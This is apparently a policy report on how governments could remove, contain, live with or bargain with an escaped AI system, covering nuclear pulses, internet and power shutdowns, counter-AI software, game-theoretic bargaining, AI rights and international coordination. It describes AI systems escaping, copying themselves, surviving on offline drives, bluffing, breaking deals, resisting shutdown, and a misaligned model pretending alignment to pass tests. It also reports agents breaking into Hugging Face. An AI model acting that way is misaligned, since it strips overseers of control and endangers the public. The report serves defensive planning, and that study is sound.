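Horton (2019) describes three parts of the pulse in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*. The first, which Vermeer's option relies on, arrives within billionths of a second and can damage electronics. The second resembles a nearby lightning strike, and Horton expected it not to harm the high-voltage grid. The third is slower and resembles a severe solar storm. It can damage the grid's transformers or make its voltage collapse.

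At its strongest, the first part of the pulse produces a field of about 50,000 volts per metre. A piece of metal one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy a small component. A long cable would pick up far more. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, so the same piece of metal indoors would pick up about 50 volts. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects that large data centres, the most obvious targets, may be especially well shielded. He sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

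One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would be less than half its peak strength across most of that area. Fields above three-quarters of the peak would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. A bigger bomb would help little, because peak field strength levels off as bombs get more powerful. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with strong fields would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The attacker would also have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover, and nobody knows how long that takes.

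For the attack to make sense, four things must all be true:

1. The pulse does enough damage to the electronics that the system needs.
2. The United States has enough suitable warheads, and missiles to deliver them.
3. The attack hurts the system more than it hurts people's ability to resist it.
4. Other nuclear powers do not retaliate.

Vermeer accepts the second assumption for a short list of targets, such as one country's data centres. The fourth assumption is much harder to accept. The United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure, which would look like the start of a nuclear war without credible communication beforehand. A foreign leader would have minutes to decide how to respond, and only the United States' word that the target was an AI system. Warning every government first would reduce that danger, but an AI system that was reading their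 messages would also learn of the attack.

Experts disagree about what a pulse would do to the power grid. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities support, published a three-year study in 2019. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, the study found that a pulse could cause a regional voltage collapse, but it did not support predictions of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, the first part of the pulse could damage digital relays, which disconnect faulty equipment to protect the grid. This damage could occur across an area as large as an interconnection, one of the large grids that supply North America.

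The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, an American defence group, disputed these findings the same year. Its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that a government relying on EPRI's methods and conclusions would fail to protect the grid. Both views raise a problem for anyone planning to use a pulse against an AI system. The grid might recover quickly enough to power the system again if EPRI is right, and hospitals and water companies could lose their electricity along with the system if the task force is right.

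EPRI's findings are also of little help in judging an attack on the scale Vermeer describes. Edison Electric Institute's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security* explains that the study considered a single explosion, and nobody has comparable evidence for 150. Randy Horton, one of EPRI's experts, told EPRI Journal that the work had covered only the transmission system, whereas a real pulse "would hit everything".

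Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. If officials know where the system is, they could cut the power to its cluster of data centres, or to the region around it, which would do much less damage than a pulse and carry little risk of nuclear war.

### Shutting down the internet

The aim of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the system from copying itself to new machines and its copies from working together. Existing copies would keep running. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

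The first is to interfere with routing. The internet consists of many separately owned networks, which constantly send one another announcements of the addresses they can reach. If the companies that run the largest networks withdrew their announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. A routing error took Facebook offline for several hours in 2021. To do this worldwide, the United States would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, although most are probably foreign and no official list of them exists. Automatic monitoring at other networks might also reverse the change. Even if the shutdown worked, a capable system might build its own routes through smaller networks.

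A government could instead attack the domain name system, which converts names, such as a newspaper's web address, into the numbers that computers use to find sites. At the top are 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run with nearly 2,000 duplicates around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this may be the more practical target. But many computers keep copies of the system's records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Vermeer calls the name system "a solution to a human problem", and an AI system may not need it because it can store millions of numbers and use them directly.

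The remaining approach is to physically disconnect networks. Networks pass traffic to each other through equipment in buildings called exchange points. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. A small number of exchange points carry a large share of the traffic, so disabling those would cause serious disruption. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it infeasible. Traffic could still travel by satellite and over companies' own private links.

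Gruetzemacher, who had reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, later argued that a shutdown need not be complete to be useful. The time it takes to copy a model supports this argument. A one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days if the shutdown left only one megabit per second. At that slower speed, a 27-gigabyte model would still take only two and a half days, and a page of text would arrive in a fraction of a second. A partial shutdown could therefore nearly stop the largest models from spreading, but existing copies could still send one another instructions.

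A shutdown would be more decisive against an agent that buys its answers from a commercial provider, because the agent could do nothing without a connection. But defenders also use the internet to trace copies, send out software fixes and talk to other governments. Vermeer points out that people would have to organise the system's removal without the internet.

### What national shutdowns cost

Governments have shut down the internet in their own countries, and the losses give some idea of what such a measure would cost. Iran's 2026 shutdown lasted from 28 February to 26 May, according to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026). The monitoring group NetBlocks estimated losses of $1.8 billion over 1,128 hours, or about $38 million a day, according to Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026).

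An official of a Tehran trade association said that Iran's internet shutdowns cost $31 million a day and that about a fifth of the workers at digital companies might lose their jobs (The Zambian Observer, *Iran internet shutdowns cost $31 million a day, official says*). A speaker at Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost at $30 million to $40 million a day and the indirect cost at $70 million to $80 million (TRT Haber, *İran'da internet kesintisinin ekonomiye zararının günlük en az 30 milyon dolar*, 2026). If the direct and indirect costs don't overlap, the total was at least $100 million a day.

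The shutdown began on the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so its cost is hard to separate from the war's. But Iran had also cut off the internet for more than a month that winter, before the attacks. The communications minister put the daily cost of the earlier shutdown at about $34.5 million, close to the lower estimates for the later one.

Iran's economy is roughly 1/300 the size of the world's, so multiplying the estimates of $31 million to $120 million a day by 300 gives a global cost of about $9 billion to $36 billion a day. The removal campaign in the previous section's example needed about 69 days to cut the chance of a surviving copy to 1%. A global shutdown of that length would cost between $640 billion and $2.5 trillion.

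Those totals are probably too low. Some Iranian institutions stayed online, and Iran's trading partners still had the internet. Richer countries also rely on it more for payments, deliveries and the control of industrial equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks an outage of a few days could cause tremendous shocks to supply chains, or even a complete breakdown. Dollar estimates also leave out the people who would die because medicine or food didn't arrive.

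In September, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if the Starlink satellite service spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. A government trying to isolate an AI system with access to satellite links could face the same choice.

### Software that fights back

Vermeer thinks counter-AI software is more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but he calls it highly speculative. Such software would not directly damage cables, power stations or electronics. He describes one kind that would deprive a rogue AI of computing power and another that would hunt it down.

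Edward Geist, a RAND colleague, suggested the first kind and called it "digital vermin". These programs would copy themselves onto computers and run useless calculations, leaving less processing time for the rogue system. They would have to be good at breaking into computers and keep changing so that the system couldn't easily delete them. They might also take up processing time that the computers need for ordinary work, such as running a hospital's records. Even if they worked, they would slow the rogue system down without deleting it.

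Ideally, the vermin would contain a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it first. Vermeer therefore treats the switch as optional, so a government might have to accept vermin it can never remove in order to get rid of the rogue system.

The second kind, the hunter/killer AI, is the only one of his options designed to delete the rogue system. Vermeer weighs the risk of losing control of the hunter too against one important advantage. The hunter could legally use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to scavenge for computing power on other people's machines. With enough hardware, the hunter might beat an unrestricted system even while under tight human control. That advantage would shrink if the rogue system had already taken over the data centres, as it might in the extreme cases Vermeer is considering.

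Nate Soares told Vox that he broadly agreed with the paper but was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check. The Vox article compares the idea to Australia's decision in the 1930s to import cane toads to eat beetles. The toads did little to the beetles and became a pest themselves.

A closer precedent is Welchia, a worm released in 2003 that broke into Windows computers, deleted a harmful worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. But Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one that served the US Navy and Marine Corps. Unlike Blaster, a rogue AI could change its methods to defend itself.

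### Bombs and power cuts

Vermeer left out microwave weapons and missile strikes on computing or power infrastructure because he thought they would be difficult to use worldwide. According to The Spectator, Soares has argued that states should be prepared to bomb data centres as a last resort, even in a country with nuclear weapons. He was discussing how to enforce a treaty against building superintelligence, so such a strike would come before a system had escaped, when it might need to hit only a few large buildings.

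To strike the right buildings after an escape, governments would have to know which ones held copies of the AI. If they knew that, the owners could usually switch the machines off, so a strike would be useful mainly where an owner or a government refused. Destroying hardware indiscriminately would leave too much behind. Even if strikes destroyed 99% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated were in operation, the remaining 160,000 could run about 11,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

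Cutting off electricity across a whole region doesn't require knowing where the copies are. Gruetzemacher treats this as a last resort, since it would threaten medical care, food and water for billions of people, and could affect them before it affected the system. Large data centres usually have generators with enough fuel for a day or more, while most homes have no generator. In a cold country, a winter power cut could stop the heating within hours.

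Cutting the power would not undo what an agent had already done elsewhere, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out, and it may corrupt the system's logs. Investigators might need those logs to find other copies.

A rogue system might prevent leaders from contacting power station operators. Gruetzemacher suggests that the operators may need standing instructions to shut down if no other orders arrive. He adds that a nuclear pulse could create the same conditions. Standing instructions would be hard to test and extremely dangerous if triggered by mistake, since a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack could also cut communications.

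A government that took any of these measures would be accepting enormous, near-certain harm to prevent a disaster that experts had only predicted. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence of severe disruption is not enough to show that humanity would die out. People live in many places and can adapt, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why none of them would survive. A minister should ask for that explanation before ordering a blackout. By the same reasoning, a blackout could kill millions of people without ending humanity, so even a terrible one could be the better choice if the prediction of extinction were sound.

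### Why a copy might survive everything

A copy on an unplugged hard drive would have a good chance of surviving all of these measures. An internet shutdown or a power cut would not affect it, and neither vermin nor a hunter could reach it. A nuclear pulse would probably do it little damage, because the drive is indoors, has no long cables attached and isn't running.

Vermeer recommends combining measures, for example by attacking the system with counter-AI first, then shutting down the internet to stop it from spreading, and using an electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. But these measures can interfere with one another. A hunter AI needs a network to reach the system's copies, so it must finish before the shutdown or start again separately inside each isolated part of the internet. A pulse could also destroy the data centres that give the hunter its advantage.

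Containing the system before sending in the hunter, as Gruetzemacher proposes, is safer if the system is spreading quickly, because every day of hunting on an open internet gives it time to make more copies. But the hunter would then have to work more slowly, one section of the network at a time. Gruetzemacher also suggests that officials who have cut the power could disconnect the networks before turning it back on. Homes and hospitals would then have electricity again, while the surviving copies would stay largely cut off from one another.

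Many of the difficulties Vermeer describes come from his assumption that the United States must act alone and quickly. He concludes that governments could do better if they planned together before a crisis. Each could then isolate the machines and networks on its own territory at an agreed time, and none would have to explode a nuclear weapon above another country.

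## Could a government live with, or bargain with, a system it cannot remove?

A government could probably live with an escaped system of limited power, as long as hospitals, power companies and food suppliers could keep working through its attacks. Bargaining with a system strong enough to threaten the state is more doubtful, because either side might break the deal once it became the stronger one. Nobody has negotiated with an escaped AI system, so the arguments about bargaining rest on mathematical models and the history of human wars.

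### Working through the attacks

In December 2015 hackers cut off the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring the supply within about six hours without first getting their control computers back. Hardening against an AI system aims for the same result, which is to keep people supplied with electricity while the attacker is still there.

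Manual backups work only if the equipment has manual controls and somebody on the staff knows how to use them. Separating networks also helps. When the NotPetya malware hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it destroyed nearly all the servers that held the company's records of its users and machines. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the server offline. A government can require important companies to keep offline copies of such records. Separation isn't perfect, because people still carry files between networks, as Stuxnet showed in Iran.

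Reserves of food, fuel and medicine are less reliable against an AI system than against a storm, because the system can attack again before they are refilled. Suppose a town keeps 30 days' supply of medicine, and an attack stops deliveries for ten days at the start of every 60. Between attacks, suppliers can deliver 10% more than the town uses, which replaces only five of the ten days' supply used during each attack. The fifth attack would empty the reserve. If suppliers could deliver 20% more, they would replace all ten days' supply each time and the town could continue indefinitely, so spare delivery capacity can matter more than a larger reserve.

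*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND, proposes a strategy for rivalry between states on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Despite its name, it is not a plan for living with an escaped system. Frelinger and Mueller worry about a race in which each state expects that whichever reaches AGI first will gain a lasting advantage. Their strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

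Frelinger and Mueller drew on the Cold War, when each superpower could survive a surprise attack and hit back, which made attacking pointless. Only part of this carries over to an escaped system. A government can threaten a rival state's cities, but a system scattered across other people's computers may have nothing to threaten. Making the AI industry harder to disrupt could even help the system if its copies are running in the data centres that the government has made more resilient.

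*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, is closer to what a government would need. It treats AI accidents as a normal part of life and identifies ways for individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and governments to withstand them. It also suggests that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound over time, which gives a government a reason to build resilience before any system escapes. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a series of RAND exercises about a robot insurgency named stronger critical infrastructure as one of three priorities and stressed building it before the crisis.

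Hardening limits the damage from attacks on machines and supplies, but it would do little against a system that could design a new disease. It also leaves the system free to improve.

### Why both sides might prefer a deal

In 1995 the American political scientist James Fearon set out what is now the standard model of war as a failure of bargaining. Two sides want the same resources. They can fight, and the winner takes everything but both sides suffer losses, or they can agree to a split. Since war wastes resources, some split should leave both sides better off than fighting would. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this model to a conflict between people and AI systems.

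Suppose humans and the system could go to war over the world's computing power, worth 1 in total. Humans would win with probability 0.6. Fighting would reduce the humans' expected payoff by 0.2 and the system's by 0.1.

- Humans can expect 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from a war.
- The system can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

The system would therefore accept any split that gives humans less than 0.7, and humans would accept any share above 0.4. Both sides would prefer any split between those two figures to war. The range is 0.3 wide, which is the total cost of the war. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains that such a range exists whatever each side's chance of winning, as long as war is costly. If the humans' chance of winning were only 0.3, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.4, so a deal would still be possible but humans would get less.

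Hardening improves the humans' bargaining position. If better backups halved their losses from fighting to 0.1, they could refuse any share below 0.5.

Goldstein limits his analysis to systems roughly as powerful as humans. People don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, because the ants can't do them enough harm. Even a superintelligent system would face some physical limits, but people still might not be able to inflict serious losses on it in a war.

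### What if they disagree about who would win?

Suppose humans put their chance of winning at 0.9, while the system puts its own chance at 0.6. At least one is wrong. Humans insist on at least 0.7 of what is at stake, and the system insists on at least 0.5. These demands add up to 1.2, so no split can satisfy both.

Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI systems. Developers often measure models with exam-style tests, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of winning a war from a test score. There has never been a war between humans and AI systems to learn from. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently, and human leaders who can't imagine software as an opponent may assume they will win. Each side has a reason to bluff, and a bluff is more likely to work when nobody can check it. OpenAI took twelve days in July to find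 out what agents on its own machines were doing, so a government would struggle to judge the strength of a system that was hiding from it.

If war did break out, it might be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare each other's civilians or avoid using gas, partly because each side has similar things to lose. An AI system may have no civilians or cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. He also adapts an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955. Governments would announce a "price list" matching each human city to a computing cluster that they would destroy if an AI system destroyed that city. But Goldstein acknowledges that the clusters may be inside human cities.

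### Why a promise might not last

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose humans and an AI system are bargaining over a pot worth 1 in each of five equal periods. Whoever wins a war keeps the pot for the remaining periods. The humans' chance of winning is 0.6 now but will fall to 0.2 after the first period, and nothing can force either side to keep a promise.

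If humans fight now, they can expect 5 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 2.8. If they wait, the system can offer them at most the whole pot in the first period, which is worth 1. The system could then expect 4 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 3.1 from a war over the remaining four periods, so it would not accept a deal worth less. This leaves at most 0.9 for humans. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 to them, so they should fight now.

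The war would still be wasteful, because both sides would do better under a deal that gave humans 2.9 in total and the system 2.1. The system can expect only 1.9 from fighting now. It might offer this deal sincerely, but after the first period it would have no reason to honor it, and the humans know that. Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state acting to prevent this kind of shift in power.

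A slower decline changes the calculation, as Fearon argued in later work that Goldstein cites.

| | Sudden fall | Gradual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Humans' chance of winning in each period | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Value to humans of fighting now | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Most that humans could get by waiting | 1.9 | 3.1 |

In the gradual case, humans can take the first period's pot and still be strong enough to bargain in the second. They have no reason to start a war, although they end up just as weak.

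Goldstein recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the example where the humans' chance of winning falls suddenly, waiting could be as good as fighting if that chance never dropped below 0.425. An escaped system would not obey a cap, but a government might slow its growth by denying it compute.

Some deals would change the balance of power between humans and the system. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the system in every later negotiation, while letting it improve itself would weaken humans. Goldstein doubts that the two sides could compromise on such terms, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the system.

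The humans' chance of winning could also rise, for instance if an escaped copy fell behind the newer models defending against it. The system would then have a reason to strike first. If that chance were going to rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the system's expected payoff would be 1.9 from fighting now and at most 1.6 from waiting. A government that expects to win eventually may therefore need to offer the system something lasting, such as storing its weights instead of deleting them.

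### What could make a promise credible?

People who don't trust each other often leave a deposit with a third party as a guarantee. In the example of a sudden fall, humans would need a guarantee worth at least 0.9, which is how much more fighting now is worth to them than waiting. The system couldn't hand this over in advance, because the value of waiting already assumes that it gives up everything in the first period. Someone would have to keep the guarantee safe from the system after it became stronger than humans.

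Chips that stop working unless the authorities renew their licences could serve as such a guarantee, if the system couldn't forge the licences or make its own chips. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) mention a harsher possibility, a "dead hand" that would destroy resources the system values if it took over. A false alarm could trigger the dead hand, and humans would probably need many of the resources it destroyed.

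Humans would also struggle to make credible promises. A new parliament can repeal the last one's laws, and if researchers discovered a reliable way to remove the system, voters would want the government to use it. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, and use them when bargaining with one another. Such commitments would be less useful to a government that couldn't verify them. The government might have to ask another AI system to verify them, and would then have to trust that system.

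### Would legal rights for AI make people safer?

Salib and Goldstein try to avoid one enormous promise by replacing it with many small ones that a court can enforce. They start with an AI system that belongs to a company but has different goals. The company wants to switch it off or retrain it, and the law would help the company do so. The system can protect its goals only by overpowering people. Salib and Goldstein give the possible results these invented values:

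| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

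In one version of the model, a right not to be switched off gives the AI a reason to obey, but this result depends on the exact payoffs. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying humans who exploit it and only 1,000 by attacking them, while the humans get 3,500. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving a peaceful AI alone. They would also have a reason to withdraw the right whenever honoring it became a burden.

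Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. A contract not to go to war would be useless, since the winner could destroy the court. But a court can enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack. Rights would also give the AI something to lose, so fines could begin to deter it.

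The model's result is less robust than this suggests, because it ignores *discounting*, the tendency to value future gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades. But with their figures, if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than attacking is worth. For trading to be the better choice, the decline has to be smaller than 0.06% per trade. More valuable trades would help, but an AI that expected to outgrow its need for people would value future trades less.

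Even with trade, a side that expects the other to attack does better by attacking too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Peace is therefore stable only if each side believes the other wants it.

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners.

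To bargain with an AI, people also need something to sell it. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could remain valuable even to an AI that was better at everything. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either on research worth $1,000 or on ten safety inspections, while a person can do one inspection an hour. Each inspection costs the AI $100 in lost research, so it gains by paying a person $50 to do one. But an AI can copy itself. If running another copy costs $5 an hour, that copy can do each inspection for 50 cents, and no one will pay a person more than that. The AI might still buy land or electricity from people, but only until they had sold what it wanted.

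Some experts fear that giving AI systems rights would outlaw an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law can resolve conflicts with AI rights in the same way it resolves the frequent conflicts between human rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also favours balancing rights, but notes that any recall of AI systems with fundamental rights would have to respect those rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and the compute they need to exist, which would leave little room for an off-switch.

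Any legal process would have to be fast, because few courts could hold a full hearing in the time the July agents needed to break into Hugging Face. A law could let officials pause a system first and hear its case afterwards. Pausing a system doesn't destroy it if somebody keeps the weights.

Offering rights to a system that has already escaped could also encourage others to escape. A government could reduce this incentive by offering better terms to systems that stay under their developers' control.

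### Who signs for a thousand copies?

A deal with one copy is of little use if the others ignore it. Salib and Goldstein think that copies with identical goals, if they could coordinate, would act as a single decision-maker. The behavior of the July agents gives this some support, although about 500 of the 1,200 on the message board did not join the attack. Copies may also become less alike as they gain different experiences, or if somebody retrains one.

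Even very reliable copies would be a problem in large numbers. If each of 1,000 copies had a 99.9% chance of keeping a deal for a year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all would keep it would be only about 37%. One breach would not necessarily start a war, but the government and the other copies would have to agree on how to respond.

Human criminals have shown how such deals can fail. In 2024 the American company Change Healthcare paid hackers about $22 million after they stole its data. The group's leaders kept the money, but the partner who carried out the attack still had a copy of the data. A second group then demanded another payment.

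Copies of an AI system might help enforce a deal on one another. *Against Coercion* argues that AI systems would benefit from a contract that protected them from each other as well as from people. It leaves open how the law should count systems that can copy themselves. This matters especially for Goldstein's suggestion that AI systems could take part in democratic institutions, because a system could create extra voters by copying itself.

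Goldstein also suggests building AI systems in many different ways, so that they find it harder to act together against people. This could make a joint attack less likely, but it would also make it harder for a government to reach a deal with all of them. A government might therefore prefer one powerful opponent that can control its copies to hundreds of weak ones that can't agree with each other.

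### Does it matter what the system wants?

The bargaining model assumes that the system wants something it can share. A system that wants more computing power might settle for 40% of the supply, but one that wants to make sure nobody can ever switch it off may reject any deal that leaves people able to do so.

Salib and Goldstein reply that a government need only watch what a system does and doesn't have to know whether it is conscious, just as a shopkeeper doesn't need to understand a customer's mind. This is reasonable for small trades in which each side can see what it is getting, but less reassuring for a long peace, because a system that planned to break the deal later would behave well until then. In one experiment they describe, Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, which reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its tests.

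A government can choose terms that require less trust. If it supplies computing time one week at a time, it loses at most a week's supply if the system breaks the agreement. Handing over a data centre in return for ten years of good behaviour requires the government to predict what the system will want in ten years.

### Tolerating a system without deciding to

A government may also end up tolerating a system without making a deal with it. An escaped system that sold cheap and useful work through ordinary-looking companies could gain customers who wouldn't want it removed. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists the gradual displacement of people from decision-making as a security risk separate from losing control to a rogue superintelligence.

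Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues gave the best-known account of this process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and economies have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, institutions can prosper without most people, who then lose much of their power to object. The effects reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers have more money to lobby for laws that help them replace more. People could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system rebelled.

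Each decision to leave a harmful system in place may look sensible to the person making it. Suppose a system does $1 billion of harm a year. Replacing it would cost $5 billion now, and the cost rises by $3 billion each year as more businesses come to depend on it. A minister who looks four years ahead compares $4 billion of harm with a cost of $5 billion and leaves the system alone. A year later, replacing it would cost $8 billion, so the decision is even easier. After 20 years the harm adds up to $20 billion, four times what it would have cost to replace the system at the start.

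The process isn't inevitable. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money, or require that certain decisions be made by humans rather than AI. Oil wealth has made some governments less dependent on their citizens' taxes, but Norway has remained democratic. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that such rules are easier to establish before people lose their bargaining power.

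Hardening can slow this drift as well as limit the damage from attacks. A hospital that regularly spends a day working without AI keeps its staff in practice and finds out what it can no longer do. Those days cost money and seem wasteful when nothing goes wrong, so a hospital under financial pressure will be tempted to cancel them.

### Is accommodation just surrender by stages?

In the example of gradual decline, the best share humans could hope for in any single period falls from 0.7 in the first to 0.3 in the last, without a war. When they sign it, each new deal is better for them than fighting. But the system may use the computing power it gains from one deal to strengthen its position for the next, while businesses become more dependent on it. By the time people regret the first deal, they may be too weak to reverse it.

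Defenders of accommodation can reply that a government that has already failed to remove a system may have no better option. Suppose the entire pot is worth 1, and another attempt at removal has a 10% chance of winning it, but humans lose 0.2 whether or not it succeeds. The attempt's expected value is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 humans get if they let the system have the entire pot. Societies also live with many harms they can't eliminate, including influenza and computer viruses, without usually calling this surrender.

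Each argument can be right about a different kind of system. If an escaped copy is falling behind the defenders' newer models, accommodating it for a few years could do less harm than attacking it and leave people in a stronger position. The argument about surrender is much more convincing for a system that can improve itself or acquire its own chip factories.

If a government bargains with such a system, it should avoid concessions it can't take back. For example, it can stop supplying electricity if it still controls the power station, but it can't take back knowledge of how to build chips once it has shared it.

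## How do other states change the options?

An escaped system becomes an international problem as soon as one copy runs on a machine in another country, where the developer's government has no authority. If that country's government refuses to act, the system can spread again from there, even after every copy elsewhere has been removed. States have agreed on very little that would prevent this. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but by mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff it.

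### Copies on foreign soil

A government that wants to remove a copy from a machine in another country can ask that country for help, which takes time, or break into the machine, which may violate the country's sovereignty. French police did the latter in 2019. They seized a server that controlled Retadup, a worm that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and used it to disable the worm on more than 850,000 machines, most of them in Latin America. The same year, France's defence ministry declared that a state that causes effects on French territory by digital means may be breaching French sovereignty. Britain's government doubts that international law contains such a specific rule, so the law is unsettled.

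Removing a worm from home computers helps their owners, but deleting an AI system from a foreign military's data centre would look like an attack. Officials there would have to decide quickly whether to believe the explanation they were given.

The number of countries that have to cooperate depends on the hardware the model needs. A copy that needs fourteen specialised chips can run only where such chips exist, while a small model could run almost anywhere. If 20 countries had suitable hardware and each independently had a 95% chance of cooperating, the chance that all 20 would cooperate would be about 36%.

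### Why each government might wait for the other

Suppose copies of a system are running in two countries, A and B. Left alone, the system will do 10 units of damage to each. Containing it costs a country 3 units, because businesses lose their computers for a while. But containment works only if both countries do it, since copies in one can reinfect the other. The invented payoffs are:

| | B contains | B does nothing |
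|---|---|---|
| **A contains** | A −3, B −3 | A −13, B −10 |
| **A does nothing** | A −10, B −13 | A −10, B −10 |

Both countries do best if both contain the system. But if A expects B to do nothing, A should do nothing too, because acting alone would add the cost of a shutdown without preventing the damage. A should act only if it thinks B is more than 30% likely to act. If containment cost 8 units instead of 3, that threshold would rise to 80%. Governments therefore need less trust in each other when containment is inexpensive and well rehearsed. They can also proceed in stages, each isolating a few data centres and checking that the other has done the same.

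Some measures are worth taking alone. Suppose containing the system at home would cut state A's damage from 10 to 6, but taking the measure would itself set A back by 3. A would then lose 9 in total by acting alone and 10 by waiting, so it should act whatever state B does.

The payoffs change if B hopes to use the system. A country that is behind in AI might see an escaped model as a free copy of technology it couldn't build. Suppose B expects to gain 8 units by keeping it. Doing nothing now gives B −2, which is better than the −3 it would get from joint containment, so B will refuse to help contain the system whatever A does. A knows this, so it has no reason to contain the system either.

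A could still pay B to cooperate. B would want more than 1 unit, and A would gain 7 from joint containment, so any payment between those amounts would help both. If B expected to gain more than 14 units from the system, it would want more than A was willing to pay. B may also overestimate its ability to control a system that escaped from more experienced developers. Evidence that convinced B's own engineers of this could do more than a payment to persuade B to cooperate.

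### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists want to prevent the escape by threatening the project that might cause it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

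If a state builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, its rivals are in danger. If it keeps control, it could dominate them. In either case the rivals have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues set out an example of how the attacks might escalate:

1. Spying on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
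2. Covert sabotage, such as making training runs go wrong or chips fail.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a standoff, in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage, is already the default because large AI projects are so hard to protect. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in.

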